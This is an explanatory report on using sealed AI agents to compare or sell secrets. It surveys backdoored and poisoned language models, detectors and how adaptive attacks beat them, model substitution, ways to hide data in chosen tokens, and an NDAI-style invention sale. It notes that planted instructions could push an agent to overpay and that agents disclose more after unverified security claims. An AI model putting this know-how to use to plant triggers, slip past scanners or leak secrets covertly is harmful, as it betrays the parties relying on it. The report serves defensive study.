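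Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences on simpler versions of the backdoor. After odd-looking words were deleted, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time, and it failed in the other cases only because the deletions had shortened the inputs. A scanner for suspicious outputs found nothing. The third defence, which mixes each input with other text and measures how the answers vary, worked only if the extra text happened to push the input past the threshold.

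Sending similar texts of different lengths would expose this backdoor, but a tester would have to think of varying the length. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is who is speaking. The paper also cites triggers that an attacker scatters across a conversation, and a backdoor triggered by retraining the model, which a cautious buyer might do to remove any backdoors.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

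Better tests may not solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of two classes, +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, anyone can turn an input x into a slightly different input x′ for which

h(x′) = −h(x).

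The backdoor is undetectable if no program with a realistic running time can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a backdoor into any classifier with digital signatures. The trainer adds a check that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and a valid signature changes the answer. Only someone with the key can produce valid signatures, so a tester who queries the classifier will practically never find an input that triggers the backdoor. If one random string in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a billion guesses would have about three chances in 10³⁰ of success. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the existence of these "one-way functions".

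An intermediary that answers only YES or NO is a classifier of the two plans, so A can't rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many test questions the intermediary passes. The proof does not guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who examines the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, in two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, a backdoor can survive full inspection of the weights and training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Detecting this would require solving problems that researchers believe are infeasible, one about lattices and the other about finding a sparse pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA). The proof does not cover language models, which are far more complicated and whose training repeatedly changes the starting numbers.

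Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Two remedies don't depend on finding the backdoor. The trainer can prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the client supplied, but the proof takes much more computation than the training, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise. The client can also add random noise to every input, which neutralises the backdoor if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers it. For text, a rough equivalent is having a separate model reword both plans before the comparison. That would probably destroy a trigger made of exact characters, but not one based on a topic.

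### How few documents a poisoner needs

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model. By Microsoft's account, the model behaved normally until the prompt contained a particular tag, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Hubinger's team trained the backdoor into the model deliberately, so the paper does not show that an outsider could plant one through the public web.

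In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for large models. However, producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing a secret, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

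In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. The table shows how often a finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary file path in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string in text the agent reads |
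|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor was stronger in larger models, while the planted preference for a name faded more in them. The experiments covered different model sizes and behaviours, so it's too early to say which pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run of the largest model. That rate is low, and an intermediary that answers only once also gives an attacker one try instead of 32.

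Ordinary testing would have missed these backdoors. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The most effective poisoned documents looked like normal technical writing, which makes them hard to filter out.

An attacker who can alter the smaller data sets used for fine-tuning needs much less poisoned data. Wen and colleagues reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples, although the attack only had to make the model give a wrong label. If A and B commission a model trained for their task, they should find out who supplied the training examples.

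### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that is designed to reconstruct a backdoored model's unknown trigger. It uses three common properties of such models: they focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, they tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them, and they often react even when only part of the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to produce fragments of its poisoning data and ranks the most suspicious pieces.

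*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which differs each time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. A backdoor that reveals A's filing date would probably also be harder for the scanner, because its reply would vary with A's plan.

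The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in what the model repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

Other methods monitor the model's internal calculations as it runs. In models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, simple classifiers of these calculations scored above 99% at detecting imminent misbehaviour (guessing scores 50%). But how well such methods work depends heavily on the backdoor. When the trigger depended on context, two detectors of this general type scored close to guessing. The method proposed in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which doesn't rely on patterns in those calculations, was nearly perfect in the same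 case.

A detector may also look for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French. Classifiers trained to recognise the language represented inside the model still detected English through most of its later layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features responsible for switches of this kind and could suppress them, but the triggers were already known.

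An attacker who knows how a detector works can design a backdoor to evade it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. One form of the adaptation left the backdoor working every time. A scan is worth running because it can catch a careless attacker, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor planted by its developer or a skilled attacker, since either could run the same scan before releasing the model.

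### The dilemma over open weights

If A and B use an open model, both can examine and scan its weights, and check through attestation that the sealed machine has loaded them. With a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation to do any of this. But an open model also lets B practise attacks on a private copy, as described earlier. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model in a closed environment could check a private one, though someone would still have to trust the public model's judgement.

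Closed weights hinder B less than they seem to, because B can usually buy access to the same model and practise on it, as Fairoze and colleagues did.

Open weights are the better choice when the output is a YES or NO. That limit on the output restricts what B can gain by practising on the model, whereas A has no substitute for checking which model read its plan. The groups can also agree on several open models and draw one at random after both have committed to their submissions. If B's text works on only one of five models, its chance of success falls to 20%, although some attacks work on several models. The choice is harder when the output is free text, because B could gain much more by practising on an open model.

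### Hashes and audits for substituted models

To detect altered weights, A and B each compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the hash the developer publishes. A match shows that nobody changed the file after the developer computed its hash, but a host could still download the right file and then run a different one.

Substitution is a problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 24 model endpoints at three such resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether their output matched the claimed model's characteristic style. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and 37% through the resellers. A style test can't prove which model answered, and the sample is weak evidence about established hosts.

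If the host doesn't use attested hardware, a customer can only judge the model by its replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish text written by models from text written by cheaper versions with less precise weights. The programs were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A host can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

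The method in *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) is more sensitive. The auditor runs the claimed model on a local computer, calculates how surprising each of the host's replies would be if that model had written it, and counts the extreme ones. In 13 of 16 settings, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents gave the auditor at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that used another model for 10% of replies. The method falsely accused honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected a host that substituted 10% of replies, even with 400 requests.

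These audits are suited to catching a host that swaps models to save money, because it has to do so for many replies. A host that wants A's plan needs to swap the model only for the request that contains it. A YES or NO is also too short to score, so the auditor has to send separate questions, which the host can answer with the promised model. Wang and Tian's signed route records would show which host a router chose, but not which weights that host ran. For an intermediary, attested hardware is therefore much stronger evidence than an audit.

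### Recomputing the answer

Another way to check a host is to repeat its calculation. A model chooses tokens using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. With the same weights, input, settings and seed, a second computer should produce the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that, in practice, small hardware and software effects often make the results differ.

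*DiFR* (2025) measures how far each token departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same seed. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model with its normal weights from one with weights reduced to 4 bits each.

A fixed seed also makes it harder to hide a message in the text. A dishonest host could replace the random numbers used to pick each token with encrypted pieces of A's plan. The reply would read normally and have about the same word frequencies as honest text, but someone with the key could recover the plan from the choice of words. If the host has to use an agreed seed, the second computer would produce different tokens from that seed and expose the substitution.

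Nobody should be able to choose the seed alone. An operator who could try 1,000 seeds and release the most useful reply could still send about 10 bits. To prevent this, each group can commit to a random number with a hash, and the program combines the two numbers into the seed. For a one-word verdict, the program can take the more likely of the permitted answers and needs no seed.

The second computer needs both plans, so it has to be sealed too, preferably with hardware from a different manufacturer. It also can't detect a backdoor in the agreed weights. If those weights make the model encode A's filing date in its wording, both computers will produce the same text, including the hidden date.

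### Several models that must agree

Requiring a majority of independently built models to agree can limit the effect of a backdoor in one of them. Suppose three models read both plans separately and the program releases the majority answer. If the two models without a backdoor agree, the third can't change the result. If they disagree in 5% of comparisons, the backdoored model decides the answer only in those.

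How much a hostile model can leak depends on how the program handles disagreements. If the program releases NO RESULT unless all three models agree, a single hostile model can turn any answer into NO RESULT, and it can leak one bit about A's plan by choosing whether to do so. Majority voting leaks less, but B may be able to make the honest models disagree more often by writing an ambiguous plan.

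The models also have to be independent enough that one attack is unlikely to compromise them all. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the developer's architecture or training methods and only added documents to the training text. The same documents could therefore poison models from several companies that collect data from the same websites, so coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. Comparing outputs is also harder with free text, because two uncompromised models will rarely write the same page.

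### What a fully hostile model could leak

If every check has failed, the model has A's whole plan, B can decode the model's answers, and the model gives those answers without regard to their correctness. It can then leak as much information as the permitted output allows.

Ten YES/NO answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so they carry at most 10 bits. By the factor-of-k bound, they multiply B's chance of guessing a secret by at most 1,024. Adding NO RESULT as a third answer raises the number of sequences to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and the maximum information to 15.8 bits.

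A page of 500 words is about 670 tokens. With the Qwen2.5 vocabulary used earlier, each token can carry up to 17.2 bits, so the page can carry up to about 11,500 bits. The model could simply print part of A's plan. If the page has to pass as an honest report and each token leaves the model only two equally natural choices, it can still hide about 670 bits, enough for about 84 characters of text.

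| Permitted output | Most it can leak | B's best chance of guessing a random six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers, YES or NO | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| Ten answers, YES, NO or NO RESULT | 15.8 bits | 5.9% |
| One page that reads normally | 670 bits | 100% |
| One page of any tokens | 11,500 bits | 100% |

The figures hold only if each answer arrives at a fixed time and in a fixed form. The limit applies only to leakage, so all ten verdicts could still be false. Ten bits are far too few to describe an invention, but the month A will file its patent has only twelve possible values, and a hostile model could reveal it in four answers. A should therefore leave short secrets like this out of its plan even when the intermediary can answer only YES or NO.

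## A worked case: an inventor and an investor negotiate through agents

Research groups A and B wanted to compare their secrets without revealing them. An inventor who needs an investor wants to sell a secret, so the investor must learn all of it if the negotiation succeeds and should learn none of it if the negotiation fails.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. They can't return it as they could a car after a test drive. Arrow (1962) described this paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

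A buyer who hasn't seen the idea may offer what such ideas are worth on average. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains how this can destroy the market. Inventors whose ideas are worth more than that refuse the offer and leave, which lowers the average and therefore the next offer, until only worthless ideas are for sale.

Patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) help, but Arrow argued that legal protection can only be partial. Using an idea reveals some of it, employees take the idea to their next job, and an idea is hard to define precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. With an NDA, the inventor also has to discover any misuse and prove it in court.

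### A sale inside a sealed machine

An AI agent can read an idea and then forget it completely. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) used this ability in a simulated marketplace where agents inspected information for buyers. Buyers got better results when their agents could inspect it before a purchase.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a sale of this kind between two agents in a TEE. Suppose an inventor has a battery process that is worth $10 million with an investor's backing and $4 million without it.

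1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to send an agent. If either refuses, the inventor develops the process alone.
2. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the idea.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. The investor's agent makes an offer or leaves. The inventor's agent accepts the offer or leaves.
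5. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor together. If either leaves, or an agreed time runs out, the program deletes the session.

The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to prove selected facts about the idea. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which facts to ask about. Someone shopping for a forklift might accept proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and end up buying an elephant. An agent that sees the whole idea can work out what to ask.

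### The price

Let V be the idea's value with the investor's backing and α the fraction of it that the inventor could realise alone. At a price P, the inventor gains P − αV compared with working alone, and the investor gains V − P. The standard model of bargaining between equals, Nash bargaining, chooses the price that maximises the product of the two gains,

(P − αV)(V − P).

This product is largest when the gains are equal, which gives

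P = (1 + α)V / 2.

For the battery process, α is 0.4, so the price is 70% of the value, or $7 million. Each side ends up $3 million better off than if they had not met. Without the TEE, the model predicts that the inventor reveals nothing, because the investor could take whatever it saw. The inventor then earns $4 million and the investor earns nothing.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

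If the idea is valuable enough, a company that provides the sealed hardware may be tempted to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that k providers must collude to recover it. Suppose the colluders share the idea's value V equally. Each breach is detected with probability p, independently of the others, and if any is detected, every colluder pays a penalty C.

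The chance that all k breaches stay hidden is (1 − p)ᵏ. Theft doesn't pay if each colluder's expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

(1 − p)ᵏ · V/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) · C.

Solving for V gives the largest value that is safe:

V ≤ C · k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Providers that must collude | Chance that each breach comes to light | Largest safe value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.11C |
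| 3 | 10% | 1.1C |
| 1 | 50% | C |
| 3 | 50% | 21C |

The paper states the same limit, but the line before it uses pᵏ as the chance of detection. pᵏ is the chance that all k breaches are detected, when detecting one would be enough to expose the theft. With three providers and p = 50%, this mistake would reduce the limit from 21C to 0.43C.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that three providers could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They put p at 0.5%, but assume that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect. They set C at $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose all its future profit from confidential computing. If detection is independent, as in the formula above, the limit falls to about $340 million.

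A more serious problem is that the agents have to read the whole idea to bargain over it. Dividing the secret protects it in storage, but once a model reads it in an ordinary TEE, breaching that one machine exposes the secret. Secure multi-party computation would avoid this but is too slow for a large model. With k = 1, the limit is about $38 million, which would still cover the battery process.

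The thief might be an employee rather than the company. For an employee who would lose $1 million in earnings and fines, the same formula gives a limit of about $5,000, so the physical precautions against attacks like TEE.fail matter at least as much as the provider's fear of losing business.

If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor can show only part of it. For example, if the limit were $5 million and the process could be split in half, the inventor would sell one half for $3.5 million and earn $2 million from the other on their own. The total of $5.5 million is more than $4 million but less than $7 million. Many ideas can't be split because one half gives away the other.

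### Agents that misjudge the price

Stephenson and colleagues also model an investor's agent that makes random errors. Suppose an idea is worth between $0 and $10 million, with every value equally likely, and the agent tries to offer 70% of the value. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below that. The investor sets a budget cap of $7 million, which is enough to buy a $10 million idea and limits how much the agent can overpay by mistake.

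The paper concludes that the arrangement tolerates surprisingly large errors, but this depends on the price. For the largest errors it considers, up to $14 million either way in this example, the investor's expected profit as a fraction of the highest possible value is

(6 − 11θ) / 24,

where θ is the share of the value that the inventor receives. The investor makes a profit only if θ is below 6/11, or about 55%. At 70%, it loses about $710,000 per negotiation on average.

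Investors can tolerate smaller errors. In the same model, an investor paying 70% breaks even with errors of up to $3 million in either direction without a cap, and up to $3.6 million with one. At 60%, the cap raises the tolerable error more, from $4 million to $6 million.

The inventor's agent rejects an offer even one dollar too low, and half of all errors are underpayments, so random errors, however small, prevent half the deals. An inventor who would earn $4 million working alone has no good reason to reject $6.9 million, so the agent should have a lower minimum. Ordinary code should enforce both this minimum and the investor's cap, since either agent may misjudge the value or be talked into a bad deal.

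### How agents respond to evidence of security

The economic model assumes that the inventor's agent will show the whole idea once it is safe to do so. Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park tested this in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, published in March 2026. Ten models played the inventor's agent and replied to a request for an invention's technical details. All of them received an explanation of the sealed sale, followed by one of four descriptions of their own situation:

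- They were not in a TEE, and messages might leak.
- They were in a TEE.
- They were in a TEE, and a tool reported a valid attestation.
- They were in a TEE, but the tool reported that attestation had failed.

Each model replied five times for each of ten inventions in each situation, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the secret detail each reply disclosed, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

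| Model | Not in a TEE | Claim of a TEE | Claim and valid attestation | Claim and failed attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

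An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by 47%, so a dishonest operator could get many agents to disclose more by adding a few sentences to the prompt. A valid attestation added only 5% on average, raising disclosure in seven models and lowering it in three.

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim, but GPT-5.2 still disclosed 44% of the details. The inventor should therefore have ordinary software check the attestation before the agent receives the idea, rather than leave this decision to the agent.

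Some agents would still withhold details when disclosing them is safe. If the battery process lost value in proportion to the details withheld, an agent that disclosed 46.8% of the details would earn the inventor about $5.4 million instead of $7 million. Real ideas probably don't lose value so evenly, and a missing detail might end the negotiation.

The experiment has several limits. No agent ran in a TEE, and the attestations were invented text. Bottazzi and Park used disclosure as a proxy for how secure a model judged its environment to be, although a model might hold back for other reasons. They also scored only the opening reply, and a good negotiator may well start with a summary and give details later. At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a valid attestation scored zero, possibly because the model only reported the result of the check and waited for the next message. The judge, Claude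 Opus 4.6, was also one of the models tested.

Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried sealed negotiation in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, where the secrets were the players' planned moves. They expected more and stronger alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones than with ordinary negotiation, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not recognise that they were protected. That is plausible, but the researchers published no figures for this trial, and the unfamiliar procedure might also have discouraged negotiation.

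### What a refusal or a price reveals

After a failed negotiation, both sides still learn that there was no deal. Suppose the investor had a budget of $5 million and knows that the price would have been 70% of the idea's value. If it attributes the failure to the budget, it can infer that the idea is worth more than $7.1 million, and it may start its own research in the field. It could also narrow down the value by repeating the negotiation with increasing budgets, much as one millionaire could search for the other's fortune. The program should therefore allow only one session per idea, with a budget fixed in advance.

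The timing of a refusal could reveal part of the idea. The investor chooses its own agent, which reads everything and could leave after one minute if the process uses lithium or after ten if it doesn't. A fixed finishing time prevents this, provided the program never reports which agent left or why.

After a successful sale, the investor already has the idea, so it learns nothing more from the price. But if the payment is public, as on most blockchains, anyone who knows the 70% rule can infer that the idea is worth $10 million. If the investor's agent has been manipulated, it could also leak the investor's confidential plans to the inventor by encoding them in the last digits of the price. A price in whole dollars up to $7 million can carry almost 23 bits, while one rounded to the nearest $100,000 can carry about 6.

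Some information gets out before the agents meet. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company that offers to buy a house, which suggests there is oil underneath. Stephenson and colleagues note that just knowing something is possible can save rivals years of work, as news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have done during the Second World War. The TEE can't delete what the investor learned from the invitation, so the inventor should describe the field there as broadly as possible.

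### What a hostile submission could do

The investor's agent has to read the inventor's description, which may contain planted instructions to pay the full budget for a worthless idea. The economic model doesn't cover this, because it assumes errors are random and average zero, whereas an attacker always pushes the price in the same direction. The cap limits the investor's loss, so an investor should not authorise $7 million unless it can afford to lose that much. The minimum price protects the inventor if the investor's agent persuades the inventor's agent to sell for a dollar.

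A dishonest inventor may not need to plant instructions, because leaving out context can also raise the price. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a seller can gain this way even when the buyer's agent inspects everything on offer. In the paper's example, adapted here to the battery, the process seems to have a 10% chance of working in a factory. One test result raises that to 40%, but together with a second result the chance is only 20%. The inventor gets a better price by showing only the first.

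They propose letting the buyer's agent get more information about an offer before deciding on it. In the battery sale, the investor could load scientific papers and test data into the TEE beforehand, so its agent could check the inventor's account without an internet connection.

### What the economic model leaves out

The model assumes that the investor's agent can determine what the idea is worth by reading it. But valuing a new battery process might take months of laboratory work. The investor could make part of the payment depend on later tests, but the two sides would then need a contract, and perhaps a court, to settle disputes about the results.

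Both sides must also know how much the inventor could earn alone. If the inventor falsely claims they could realise 80% of the value, the formula raises the price from $7 million to $9 million. Investors can similarly mislead their own agents. *Sealed Trade Protocol* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $100,000 but sets a limit of $80,000. Sealing the negotiation hides how quickly each agent conceded, but it doesn't stop people from misstating their limits.

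Finally, the inventor still knows the idea after selling it and could sell it again. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, which a buyer could require the seller to take after the deal. A human inventor can't forget on demand as an agent can. The TEE protects the idea until the sale, but afterward the investor still needs a patent or an enforceable contract.

### Prototypes and planned tests

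No public service appears to sell inventions in this way yet. *awesome ndai*, a list of resources for developers, consists mainly of tutorials, sample applications and test environments.

*DealProof*, by the programmer kkoci, uses agents to negotiate the price of datasets. Its program runs in a TEE, but the agents call Claude through Anthropic's ordinary service, so the negotiation leaves the TEE. The program also stores the result and returns it with a full transcript. The buyer's agent sees only a description of the data. The program checks that a list of hashes matches the one the seller advertised, but a seller could produce such a list from a worthless file, so the buyer still has to pay for data unseen. The payment system runs only on a test network.

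EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* lists Molt Negotiation among the company's favourite entries in a February 2026 competition. According to MEXC, Molt Negotiation keeps each agent's strategy in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and passes only public offers between the agents. This protects the bargaining positions but gives a buyer no way to inspect a secret idea.

The Sealed Trade Protocol lets people list patents, among other goods. However, its developer wrote in *The problem no one names* that the agents still ran on users' own computers, where the negotiation messages were visible. Payments worked only on a test network, and nobody had audited the code.

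ARIA, the British research agency that funded Bottazzi and Park's study, plans to run a larger trial through its *Scaling Trust* programme, to which it has committed nearly £50 million. In early 2027, it expects to open an arena for competing AI agents. It plans to have the agents run organisations in a small economy, where they will trade, make payments and sell real products.
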